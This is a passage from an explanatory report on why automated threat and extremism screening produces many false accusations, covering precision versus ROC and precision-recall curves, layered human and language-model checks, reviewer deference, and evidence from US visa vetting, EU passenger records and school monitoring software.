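The false positive rate behind each number can be calculated from the formula for precision. For the simple model it is about 3% in every row. For the trained model it stays between 0.5% and 0.8%, and probably varies because the results are averaged over samples that contain few phishing pages. The models were as good at the bottom of the table as at the top, but the share of their flags that were correct fell from nine in ten to one in ten or fewer.

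The models also differ more when the base rate is low. At a base rate of 24%, the three models are within eight percentage points of one another, and a buyer might reasonably choose the cheapest. At 0.05%, the trained model's flags are six times as likely to be right as the simple model's.

The developers in the same project also found that an older public dataset of 60,000 pages could make a detector look better than it is. Almost half of the dataset's phishing pages had titles such as "404 Not Found", compared with about 15% of its harmless pages, because the fraudulent sites had disappeared before anyone saved them. A detector could have scored well on that dataset partly by learning to recognise error messages, which would not help it detect phishing pages that still worked.

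### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Many developers report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which depends only on recall and the false positive rate and so does not reflect how rare the threat is. For the models in the table above, the ROC curves at base rates of 24% and 0.05% would be the same except for sampling noise.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so it drops as targets become rarer and precision falls. Saito and Rehmsmeier argued in 2015 that this makes it more informative than a ROC curve when one class is much larger than the other. Huang and colleagues, who tested the precision formula on financial announcements, cite this argument.

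The difference is partly one of scale. If one item in 2,000 is a target, most flags can be right only at thresholds in the leftmost tenth of a millimetre of an ROC plot 20 centimetres wide. The simple phishing model and the trained one, with false positive rates of about 3% and 0.7%, would be about half a centimetre apart horizontally on that plot. On a precision-recall plot for a base rate of 1%, they have precisions of 22% and 54%.

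In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that many researchers are wrong to conclude from this that the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision approximates, is the better single number for rare targets. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make it.

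Their argument starts from a way of writing the two areas so that they can be compared. Pick a target at random and set the threshold at its score. Then

AUC = 1 − average of (false positive rate at that threshold)

precision-recall area = 1 − average of ((1 − b) × false positive rate / share of all items flagged)

where b is the base rate. The quantity inside the second average is the share of flags that are wrong. The two areas therefore use the same false positive rates, but the second divides each by the share of items that the system flags at that threshold. This gives a lot of weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, where the system flags very little.

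Suppose a test contains 100 targets and a detector ranks a harmless post first and a target second. Swapping them raises the precision at that target from 50% to 100%, which adds half a percentage point to average precision. If instead a harmless post is 1,000th and the 50th target is 1,001st, swapping them raises the precision at that target from 4.995% to 5%, an improvement about 10,000 times smaller. Both swaps add the same amount to AUC. The better measure depends on what the detector is for, not on how rare the targets are. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and only the top of the ranking matters, as when a company chooses a few molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUC when missing a target is the worse error, as in early screening for cancer.

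The emphasis on the top of the ranking also affects fairness. A developer who tries to maximise the precision-recall area gains most by improving the detector for groups with higher base rates, because more of their members tend to receive high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of people were targets. Choosing improvements by AUC helped both groups about equally, while choosing them by precision-recall area favoured the group with more targets. In the more realistic version of the simulation, the second method made the detector worse for the other group. On four real datasets, the effect was weak or mixed where the groups had similar base rates and grew as the base rates diverged. Choosing one hate speech detector for all of HateDay by its overall average precision would risk favouring India, where 1.7% of tweets were hateful, over Kenya, where 0.2%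 were.

AUC still doesn't show how many flags will be right. The criticism is of using the area under one curve to choose between models, and McDermott and colleagues say the curves themselves remain useful for showing people how a detector would perform. Someone who knows what recall they need can choose better by comparing the models' precision at that recall than by comparing either area. At a base rate of 0.05%, the simple phishing model has an average precision of 22%, compared with 10% for Gemini. But when each has to catch 90% of the phishing pages, 1.5% of the simple model's flags are right, compared with 3.9% of Gemini's. Gemini is therefore better when very few pages can be missed, although the simple model is better at picking out a few near-certain cases.

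## How far can further checks reduce false accusations?

The detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate finds 95 of the 100 targets among a million users and wrongly flags 49,995 other people. Its operator can reduce false accusations by raising the threshold, screening fewer people, or checking each flag again before acting on it, but each of these remedies also loses some targets.

### A stricter threshold

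How much recall a higher threshold costs depends on how far the scores of targets and non-targets overlap. Textbooks often assume that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, a detector with 95% recall at a 5% false positive rate has the centres of its two curves 3.3 standard deviations apart, which fixes its performance at every other threshold. For the million users, it would do this:

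| False positive rate | Targets found | Innocent users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 83 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 1,000 | 5.5% |
| 0.01% | 33 | 100 | 25% |
| 0.001% | 16 | 10 | 62% |

Most flags are right only in the last row, where the detector misses 84 of the 100 targets.

Few developers have the data to confirm the lower rows. If a detector flags none of 1,000 ordinary users, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, because the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is then about three divided by the number of users. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need to test the detector on about 30,000 correctly labelled ordinary users with no false positives. None of these users can be people the developer used to choose the threshold.

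A developer with fewer examples has to assume something about the shape of the tail, the thin end of the curve where the extreme scores lie. *Extreme Binary Classification* (2026) deals with the reverse problem, a classifier that must almost never miss a target. If the permitted error rate is well below one divided by the number of examples, the developer cannot set the threshold from the data alone, so the method adds a safety margin from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in big samples. This works if extreme scores become rare quickly. Otherwise, the margin may have to be so wide that the classifier no longer clears anyone. The equivalent failure in threat screening would be a threshold so high that almost no target reaches it.

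Harmless posts can also get very high scores, as HateDay showed for hate speech. In their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues found that the top 3.2% of tweets by score contained about half of all hateful tweets, but only about one in 22 of those high-scoring tweets was hateful. A threat detector would probably also give high scores to some fiction and angry arguments.

### Screening fewer people

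The operator can raise the base rate instead of changing the threshold, by screening only people identified through a tip or a known network. Half of a detector's flags are correct when the base rate is 1 / (1 + likelihood ratio). For the 95% detector, which has a likelihood ratio of 19, that is 1 target in every 20 people screened. For a detector with a ratio of 5, such as the looser of the two models that Wolfowicz and colleagues tested on Facebook users, it is 1 in 6.

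Choosing the pool is itself a test, with its own recall and false positive rate. Suppose investigators select 10,000 of the million users because of their contacts, and 40 of the 100 targets are among them. The selection has a recall of 40% and a false positive rate of about 1%, for a likelihood ratio of about 40. If the detector works as well inside the pool as outside it, it finds 38 targets and wrongly flags 498 people, a precision of 7%. That is about 37 times the precision of screening all million users, but the 60 targets outside the pool are never screened.

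The detector would probably do worse inside the pool, because people with extremist contacts are more likely than the general public to write about the same subjects as extremists. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, it would make about 2,000 false accusations and precision would fall to 1.9%.

A pool built from contacts also grows quickly. Klausen and colleagues took the names of about 5,000 starting accounts from news stories, blogs, police reports and think tanks. Adding those accounts' friends and followers produced more than 1.3 million profiles, about 260 for each starting account. A journalist could therefore enter the pool just because an ISIS supporter followed her.

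Even the accounts a person chose to follow were ambiguous evidence. The suspension model gave weight to 81 of the 2,376 ISIS-linked accounts that a user might follow. Following any of 38 of these raised the predicted chance of suspension, while following any of the other 43 lowered it. The researchers found no clear pattern in which accounts raised it and which lowered it.

Such a pool leaves out people with no known contacts and members of movements too new for anyone to have mapped. Tips depend on somebody noticing a change and being willing to report it. Pelzer still prefers this approach to monitoring everyone. He expects automated monitoring of social media to produce hundreds of cases for investigation every day, while the German police already struggle to watch the potential attackers they know about. In group discussions held for a related project, ordinary citizens largely accepted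 monitoring of known violent extremists and largely rejected mass surveillance. His proposal would support investigations already under way, so it would find few attackers unknown to the police.

### A second check on each flag

A second-stage check can be more expensive than the detector because it covers far fewer people. Suppose that it has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 18. Applied repeatedly to the flags that remain, it gives these results:

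| Stage | Cases to judge | Targets still flagged | Innocent users still flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1,000,000 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| One check | 50,090 | 86 | 2,500 | 3.3% |
| Two checks | 2,585 | 77 | 125 | 38% |
| Three checks | 202 | 69 | 6 | 92% |

The likelihood ratios multiply, so after two checks the combined ratio is 19 × 18 × 18, or about 6,200, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 0.62 to 1. The recall rates also multiply, so after three checks the system has missed 31 of the 100 targets. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the same rule for language models that search software for security holes, and finds that a second stage helps most when real holes are rare.

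Large platforms already chain systems in this way. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a live video moderation system in which a lightweight router removes 97.5% of the traffic and a large language model ranks the rest. In online tests on 12 kinds of violation, adding the ranker improved precision by about 19%. Most violations on a video platform are far more common than terrorism, so we can't infer much from this result about how much a second stage would help with rare threats.

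The table assumes that the checks err independently, so an innocent person the detector has wrongly flagged is no more likely than any other innocent person to fail the next check. This assumption is unlikely to hold when the next check is someone reading the same posts, because a post that fooled the software often looks alarming to people too.

If reviewers repeat half of the detector's false accusations and clear the other innocent people, about 25,000 innocent people stay flagged alongside 86 targets. Precision is then 0.3% instead of 3.3%, and the review's likelihood ratio is 1.8 instead of 18. Adding reviewers would not help if they all read the same posts and made the same 25,000 errors. For half of the final flags to be right, reviewers could repeat at most 86 of the detector's 49,995 errors, or about one in 600.

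The rate at which pairs of checks fail together does not determine how often all of them fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, proves that no method of choosing among several models' answers can succeed on cases where all of them are wrong. It also treats the rate at which three models fail together as separate from the pairwise rates. For example, if three checks are each wrong on 10% of cases and each pair is wrong together on 3%, all three could be wrong together on 3% of cases or on none.

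### Language models as second readers

A language model is an obvious candidate for the second stage because it can read 50,000 cases cheaply, but language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of hundreds of models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

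These figures do not translate directly into rates of false flags. On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so the relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same person. The study does show that two models' errors are not necessarily independent, even when the models come from different companies.

When models make the same mistakes, they can outvote a model that has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

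*Agentic Security* warns most strongly against having a model judge its own flags, even with a different prompt, because the two stages are then "one detector with extra latency". It recommends a second stage that uses a different provider's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model cannot fake. Findings by Kim and colleagues suggest that changing the provider is the weakest of these options.

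A language model's error rates are also less stable than assumed in the arithmetic. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that a model's verdicts on software alerts depend heavily on the prompt's wording and on how much material the model receives at once. A second stage with 90% recall on single posts might perform quite differently on a whole account.

A model may also give too much weight to the first system's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested whether models that audit software rely too heavily on an older scanning program's findings. Its remedies, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees the program's result, came from research on people.

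### How well people check a machine's flags

People also defer to machines, sometimes heavily. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 40 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the ratings were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. If reviewers of threat flags erred as often as the very experienced radiologists did when the suggestion was wrong, about 27,000 of the 49,995 innocent people would stay flagged.

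Other experiments found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample, first alone and then with advice from an AI. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake because of good advice 29 times. Under time pressure, they did not give way more often, but their errors were larger when they did. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public both rejected correct advice from a machine more often than they accepted wrong advice.

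A survey of such research, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found nine studies with evidence of excessive deference and four without. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other studies used online workers who had no stake in the result and earned more by finishing quickly. A specialist police unit may therefore check flags more critically than the radiology figures suggest, while moderators with a quota of several hundred posts a day work in conditions more like those of the online workers.

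The way an employer organises the work also affects how many errors reviewers correct. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction meant extra work. People sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, and bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. If reviewers have to justify in writing why they cleared a flagged user, in case that person later attacks someone, clearing is likely to take more work than confirming the flag, which would push reviewers towards confirming.

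Reviewers who defer to a model also make it look more accurate than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community meetings, some with a language model's suggestions and some without. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people adopted many of them. When the researchers graded the model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its score went up. A company that calculates precision from the share of flags its reviewers confirm could overestimate its precision in the same way. Agreement between reviewers does not rule this out, because people who have seen the same suggestion tend to agree with one another, as Beck and colleagues point out.

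Showing reviewers evidence may work better than showing them a verdict. In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 online participants judged whether chatbot conversations were toxic. All of them saw the opinion of one demographic group of earlier annotators. With only that opinion, they were 49.8% accurate, about as good as guessing. Adding a strong model's prediction gave 48.2%, while adding short descriptions of relevant features that the earlier annotators tended to overlook gave 60.9%. This is an improvement but still a weak check. If participants were equally accurate on toxic and non-toxic conversations, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.6.

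### Reviewers who almost never see a real case

In all of these experiments, the machine was right fairly often. But a reviewer of the 50,090 flags would find about one real target in every 527 cases and would soon learn to expect a false alarm. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. In the original experiment, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare, and this effect is hard to remove.

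Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people in effect raised their threshold and became much more willing to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller than the combined estimate, because the larger studies found smaller shifts. Most of the experiments used base rates of 2% to 5%, about 10 to 25 times the rate of real cases among the detector's flags.

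A reviewer who expects false alarms will clear more innocent people but also miss more real targets. If two reviewers each missed 30% rather than 10% of the targets they saw, only 47 of the original 100 would still be flagged at the end, instead of 77.

Reviewers can also become too quick to see threats. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found that as threatening faces became rare in a series, participants began to see neutral ones as threatening. Which error dominates seems to depend on feedback. People who learn after each answer whether they were right become more reluctant to report a target, while in some experiments people who never found out widened their idea of what a target is. Caruso and colleagues note that in several realistic search tasks, withholding feedback removed the reluctance but did not produce the opposite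 error. Reviewers of threats seldom learn whether a person they cleared or reported was really dangerous. Judging whether a post is threatening also seems closer to judging faces than to finding an object in an image, so there is a real risk that reviewers will begin to see harmless posts as threatening.

Asking several people and following the majority does not correct an error that most of them make. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes of seven students missed more. If each person is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

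p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.489 it is 0.484. The same formula applies to an innocent post that fools more than half of the reviewers, which a larger panel would be more likely to condemn.

The same researchers also ran a field experiment on a commercial platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% but raised it to 50% among the practice images on which labellers received feedback. The labellers then missed fewer cancerous cells. Asking them for a probability instead of a yes or no, and then correcting the averaged probabilities for systematic bias, helped further. But people who become more willing to report a target usually raise more false alarms too. In threat screening, where there are 526 innocent people for every target among those flagged, even a small rise in false alarms would mean many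 more false accusations.

Reviewers agree more about explicit violence than about hate in general. When Tonneau and colleagues had two annotators decide whether hateful tweets were also violent, their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 overall, compared with 0.50 for the original labels. Agreement about violence ranged from 0.39 for the American sample to 0.79 for Indonesian tweets.

The volume of work is also a difficulty, as it was for hate speech in the HateDay study. If reading an account in context takes ten minutes, checking all 50,090 flags once takes about 8,300 hours, or 1,040 eight-hour shifts, for every million users screened. A platform with 100 million users would need 100 times as many hours.

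### Evidence from outside the posts

A check is independent if it uses evidence other than what triggered the flag, such as a purchase of bomb-making materials, a trip to a likely target, or what a relative knows about the person's plans.

Even such facts can be less independent of the first check than they look. In the survey by Clemmow and colleagues, 3.3% of ordinary participants had access to a stockpile of weapons. If the same were true of the 49,995 wrongly flagged people, a check for such access would leave about 1,650 of them. If all 95 targets had access, 5.4% of the remaining flags would be right. But people who write about shooting probably own guns more often than other people. If 10% of the wrongly flagged people had access, about 5,000 would remain and only 1.9% of the remaining flags would be right. The false positive rate of a second check therefore has to be measured among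 people whom the first system wrongly flagged, because the rate for the general public may be much too low.

A chain of checks can work when each reviewer has solid evidence to look at, as in the reporting of child abuse images. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022), by two technical directors in British intelligence, describes how software flags an image, a moderator at the company confirms that it is illegal, and an American clearing house reviews it and passes it to the authorities of the country concerned. In 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 such reports and sent 20,038 of them to local police forces. Some of the rest were incomplete or turned out not to involve abuse.

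Someone can look at the image at every step, and the image is evidence of a crime, whereas a violent post seldom proves that its author is planning anything. Levy and Robinson are sceptical of systems that would report people on the basis of account data alone, such as whom they contact and how often. Such a system would give the police a tip that amounts to "we can't explain why and we can't give you any evidence", which would almost certainly not justify surveillance or an arrest.

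Gathering independent evidence can harm the people it is meant to clear. If the police questioned the relatives or employers of everyone the 95% detector flagged, they would ask about 526 innocent people for each target, and some of those people would lose friends or jobs as a result. Less intrusive checks, such as reading the flagged post in its original conversation, therefore have to come first, even though they are the most likely to repeat the detector's mistakes.

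## What have real screening programmes found?

Governments and companies seldom publish how many people their screening programmes flagged, how many flags were correct, or an estimate of how many targets they missed. The fullest record covers the United States' vetting of immigrants, and much of it became public through an audit and lawsuits.

### The American pilots

In December 2015 a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The wife had entered the country on a fiancée visa. Within two weeks, 25 senators asked the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to look for terrorist connections in the social media accounts of visa applicants. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides on asylum, residence and citizenship, had been running small trials of such screening since 2014 and then expanded them.

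USCIS tested three ways of screening the social media of people who had arrived on fiancé(e) visas and wanted permanent residence, according to documents it released to the American Civil Liberties Union (USCIS, 2020). In the first, officers searched social media by hand. In the second, a commercial program produced scores, which officers used to choose which cases to read. In the third, another program filtered posts by location and keyword. The agency blacked out parts of 140 of the 148 pages it released, including nearly all the findings.

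The department's inspector general examined the pilots in 2016 and criticised them in *DHS' Pilots for Social Media Screening Need Increased Rigor* (2017). One pilot was meant to test whether an automated search tool could produce useful information about refugees, but nobody had defined a successful result. The inspectors had planned to assess the department's screening policies, but narrowed their review after finding that it had no performance measures and no written procedures for the pilots.

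Before the software could assess whether applicants were dangerous, it had to identify their accounts, and it often could not do so reliably. In a second pilot, refugees volunteered their user names and a tool from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, searched for their accounts. USCIS concluded that the tool was not viable, because the accounts it found did not always match the applicants and officers had to check them by hand. USCIS had never decided how reliable a match needed to be, so the inspectors could not say how far short the tool fell.

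Matching applicants to the wrong accounts adds errors on top of the false positive rate. Suppose a tool attaches a stranger's account to one applicant in five, and the strangers' posts look alarming as often as the applicants' own. One flag in five would then be about the wrong person, even if the software judged every post perfectly. Variant spellings of names make these mismatches hard to avoid. According to internal papers obtained by The Daily Beast and described in *Obama Team Did Some 'Extreme Vetting' of Muslims Before Trump*, officers learned in the trials that "Mohammed" has dozens of spellings in English but only one in Arabic.

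DHS accepted the inspector general's single recommendation, to set measurable goals and standards for the pilots. It also said that when the work began, neither the government nor private companies could screen social media on a large scale. When the findings came out, the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the department already planned to expand the checks widely.

### What the pilots turned up

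USCIS evaluated its social media screening in a briefing for the incoming Trump administration at the end of 2016. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that opposes this kind of monitoring, quotes the briefing at length. The agency had screened 12,000 refugee applicants and 1,500 people applying for other immigration benefits. Social media information helped in "a small number of cases" by suggesting further questions to ask. USCIS had not refused any of the 1,500 benefit applications solely or mainly because of what it found on social media.

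The briefing also contains a rare clue about recall. In three of the four programmes for refugees, the accounts showed no clear link to a security concern, even for applicants whom other checks had marked as possible threats. The social media screening may have missed real threats, or the other checks may have marked these applicants wrongly. USCIS did not publish how many such applicants there were, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

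The pilots screened 13,500 people, too few to prove that screening catches terrorists. If 1 applicant in 10,000 had been a real threat, that group would have included one or two. It was large enough to measure how often officers and software raised concerns about harmless people, but the published passages don't include that figure.

One tally is still readable in a redacted set of USCIS papers that opens with a memo by Taylor and Rodríguez (2016), *U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services Refugee Social Media Vetting Expansion*. Reviewers recorded whether they had found "derogatory" information, answering yes for 17 cases, maybe for 8 and no for 2,474, so they had some concern about 1% of the total. The name of the programme is blacked out, and the tally does not show what happened in those 25 cases.

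"Derogatory" also covers much more than terrorism. Draft guidance from 2017 in the same papers gives examples such as support for armed groups, a user name that refers to violence, and evidence of marriage fraud. According to an internal overview from March 2017 that The Daily Beast obtained, USCIS had no guidelines defining what in a post counted as a sign of a national security threat. Without such a definition, nobody could have said which of the 17 flags were correct.

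The draft guidance included protections against mistaken flags. An officer who wanted to use a post against an applicant had to raise it with them and consider their answer, including whether the post was a joke or written by someone else. Officers were generally not to base a decision on posts alone. The applicant's explanation could give the officer information that the post did not contain, but the officer still had to decide whether to believe it.

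Travellers at the border may have less chance to explain their posts. According to the Brennan Center, officials at a Los Angeles airport turned away a British man in 2012 over jokes he had posted on Twitter. He had promised to "destroy" America, by which he meant having a wild time there, and had repeated a television comedy's line about digging up Marilyn Monroe.

Reading accounts was also expensive. The Daily Beast reports that in 2016 USCIS had 20 people working full time on social media, at about $3 million a year. Staff time cost about $48.70 for each refugee application, nearly three times as much as for an FBI name check or fingerprint check. At that rate, reading the accounts of the roughly 14.7 million people who apply for visas each year would cost over $700 million. Reviewing an ordinary tourist would probably take less time, but USCIS warned that mass screening diverts staff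 from the targeted investigations they are trained for.

DHS nonetheless looked for a way to automate the work. In 2017 it sought a contractor whose software would assess whether applicants intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts, and produce 10,000 investigative leads a year. The internal USCIS papers excerpt a letter from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, that describes these terms. The quota was fixed regardless of how many applicants were dangerous. If there were ten in a given year, the contractor would still have had to deliver at least 9,990 other people. After protests from civil rights groups and computer scientists, the department dropped the predictive software in 2018.

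### Did collecting account names help?

Since 2019 the State Department has required nearly all visa applicants to list the social media account names they used in the previous five years. The rule affects an estimated 14.7 million people a year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *FOIA Lawsuit*. The institute challenged the rule in court, then sued for the records of a government review of whether the rule worked.

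The released records include an assessment by the National Counterterrorism Center, which checks applicants against intelligence about terrorists. The center examined its screening statistics for certain groups, whose names the government blacked out, and found that adding social media account names had "very little impact" on accuracy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Biden administration's review of the use of social media identifiers*. In April 2021 emails, an intelligence official worried that this wording would make the account names look less useful, and noted that campaign groups expected to see the report. The officials then discussed "recrafting the language". The administration finished the review in October 2021 but had not published it when the institute released the emails.

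The institute's conclusion that the policy was "totally ineffective" goes further than the evidence. The center measured only how much account names improve matching against government databases, not what an officer might learn from reading an applicant's posts, which is the purpose of the State Department's newer checks. Still, the center's finding is the closest thing to an official measurement of the policy, and officials' reaction to it gives some reason to be wary of the agencies' unpublished claims of success.

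Even a very accurate check would have had few terrorists to find. Government Executive cites an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, that the United States let in one deadly terrorist for every 379 million decisions to admit someone between 2002 and 2016. At 14.7 million applicants a year, that is about one every 26 years. The estimate rests on very few attackers and leaves out anyone the existing checks turned away, so the base rate among applicants may be higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 1 in 100,000.

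Officials have sometimes reasoned from the traits of past attackers to everyone who shares them. The Brennan Center describes a 2018 draft report for the border agency on 29 people who had carried out Islamist attacks in the United States since 2001. Most were young Muslim men, and the draft proposed using such traits as a baseline for identifying people to screen and then continuously re-evaluate. Hundreds of thousands of people who fit that description travel to the country every year, while the 29 attackers amount to fewer than two a year.

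### From looking for terrorists to reading opinions

Since 1 October 2026, the US has also required foreign journalists on I visas, Canadian and Mexican professionals on TN visas and those professionals' dependants on TD visas to set their social media profiles to public (IANS, *US expands social media checks for visas*, 2026). The rule already covered students, exchange visitors, skilled workers on H-1B visas and several other groups.

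According to the Brennan Center (2025), which objects to the plan, USCIS wants to collect account names from more than three million people a year who apply for immigration benefits, and in some circumstances those of their parents, spouses and children. USCIS responded to such objections in its published answers to public comments, saying that it would not ask for passwords or bypass privacy settings, and that officers must complete annual training. These promises restrict how officers collect information but don't limit how often they misread it. According to CDT (2025), the people affected include asylum seekers and people trying to join their families, and many already live in the United States, where the Constitution protects their speech.

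Officials now screen for opinions as well as security threats. Opinions are much easier to find than planned attacks, because they are far more common and the post itself is the evidence. A programme that looks for opinions could therefore report many flags and few errors by its own standards without identifying anyone who was going to hurt someone. Unless officials publish refusals on safety grounds separately from refusals on political grounds, nobody can tell from a rising total of refusals whether screening improves safety. The State Department does not appear to publish either number.

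### European air passengers

Official error figures do exist for airline passenger screening. Under a 2016 European Union law on terrorism and other serious crime, airlines send the police the booking records of everyone flying into or out of the EU, including their itinerary, contact details, payment method and baggage. Many governments also collect records for flights within the EU. Software compares these passenger name records (PNR) with databases, such as lists of wanted people, and with fixed criteria meant to pick out suspicious journeys. An official must review each match before the police act on it.

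The European Commission's own review of the law, which the Court of Justice of the European Union cited in its 2022 judgment on a Belgian human rights group's challenge (case C-817/19), found that officials who checked the automated matches by hand in 2018 and 2019 rejected at least five out of six of the people identified. Precision was therefore at most about 17%, counting a match as correct if it survived the official's review, whether or not the person had committed a crime. The figure also combines matches against databases, which may confuse two people with the same name, with matches against the criteria, which may pick out an innocent traveller with an unusual itinerary.

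Austria's early results were much worse. Official figures quoted by epicenter.works cover the first months of the system there, from February to the middle of May 2019:

- Airlines sent 7,633,867 passenger records.
- The software reported about 490 hits a day, or 3,430 a week, that needed checking.
- Officials confirmed 51 matches.
- Staff at the airport intervened in 30 cases.

At 490 hits a day, the software produced between about 37,000 and 50,000 hits over that period, depending on when the processing began. Only about one hit in 700 to 1,000 was confirmed. The software flagged roughly one record in 150 to 200, so even if it missed nobody, its likelihood ratio was no higher than about 200. A ratio that high would be excellent for a detector of extremist posts, but officials still got hundreds of false hits for each real one because only one record in 150,000 was a confirmed match.

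The gap between Austria's figure and the EU's is too large to be due to chance. Austria was just starting, and it counted hits on records, while the Commission counted individuals. Countries may also differ in what they call a match and how many obvious errors they filter out before counting.

For most people who were wrongly matched, the consequence seems to have been that an official read their booking details. epicenter.works warns that innocent passengers can face damaging investigations or lose the right to enter a country, but the Austrian figures include only 30 interventions. The known drawbacks are mostly lost privacy and staff time. If each check took ten minutes, 3,430 hits a week would take about 14 full-time staff to process.

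The Court accepted the system despite its errors. It reasoned that false positives and missed targets limit the system's usefulness but do not make it unsuitable, because automated processing had already identified passengers who presented a risk. It added that the system's suitability depends essentially on the manual check working properly, but did not say how many errors would be too many. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), a response from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the ruling allows error rates above 80% as long as somebody reviews the matches, and that reviewers tend to accept the computer's matches.

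Experiments on radiologists and other experts give this second objection some support, though Europe's reviewers did reject most of the software's matches. The Court also required that reviewers be able to understand why the program matched someone, which, as EDRi notes, led it to rule out self-learning AI. A language model that flags an account without a verifiable reason would have trouble meeting that standard.

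### School accounts in the United States

American schools use software from companies such as Gaggle to scan what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of suicide, violence, bullying or sexual content. The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in August 2025 that Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 from homework.

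A precision of about one-third is far better than the formula predicts for would-be killers. Gaggle's targets are much more common, since they include unhappy teenagers, and its staff review material before passing it to the school. An alert that officials took seriously did not necessarily involve a threat to anyone's life. The AP's figures do not show how many pupils in trouble the software missed.

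A wrong flag could lead to anything from embarrassment to arrest. In Lawrence, the school called in photography students because the software had flagged their pictures as nudity. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her for looking Mexican replied with a joke about killing Mexicans. According to her mother, police arrested and strip-searched the girl, who spent a night in a cell. The software had correctly detected words about killing, but adults then made the serious mistake of treating the joke as a plan.

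Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the AP that the school had not used the product as intended. He said it was meant to find early warning signs so that adults could step in before a problem reached the police, and he wished the school had treated the case as a "teachable moment". Officials in Lawrence said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and they had changed its settings to reduce false alarms.

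In Polk County, Florida, about 500 alerts over four years led the authorities to send pupils for involuntary psychiatric examinations in 72 cases. That is about one alert in seven, but sending a pupil for an examination does not show that the alert was right. Some of those pupils may have been in serious danger, and others may have gone through a frightening examination unnecessarily.

### What platforms publish

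The big platforms act on far more material than any government programme, but they publish much less about how often they are wrong than about how much they remove. Meta reports each quarter how many terrorism-related posts it removed, how many of those removals users appealed, and how many posts it restored. Restorations are a poor measure of errors because many people never appeal, especially if they have lost their whole account or are afraid to defend a post that a company has labelled terrorist, and because reviewers can repeat the original mistake.

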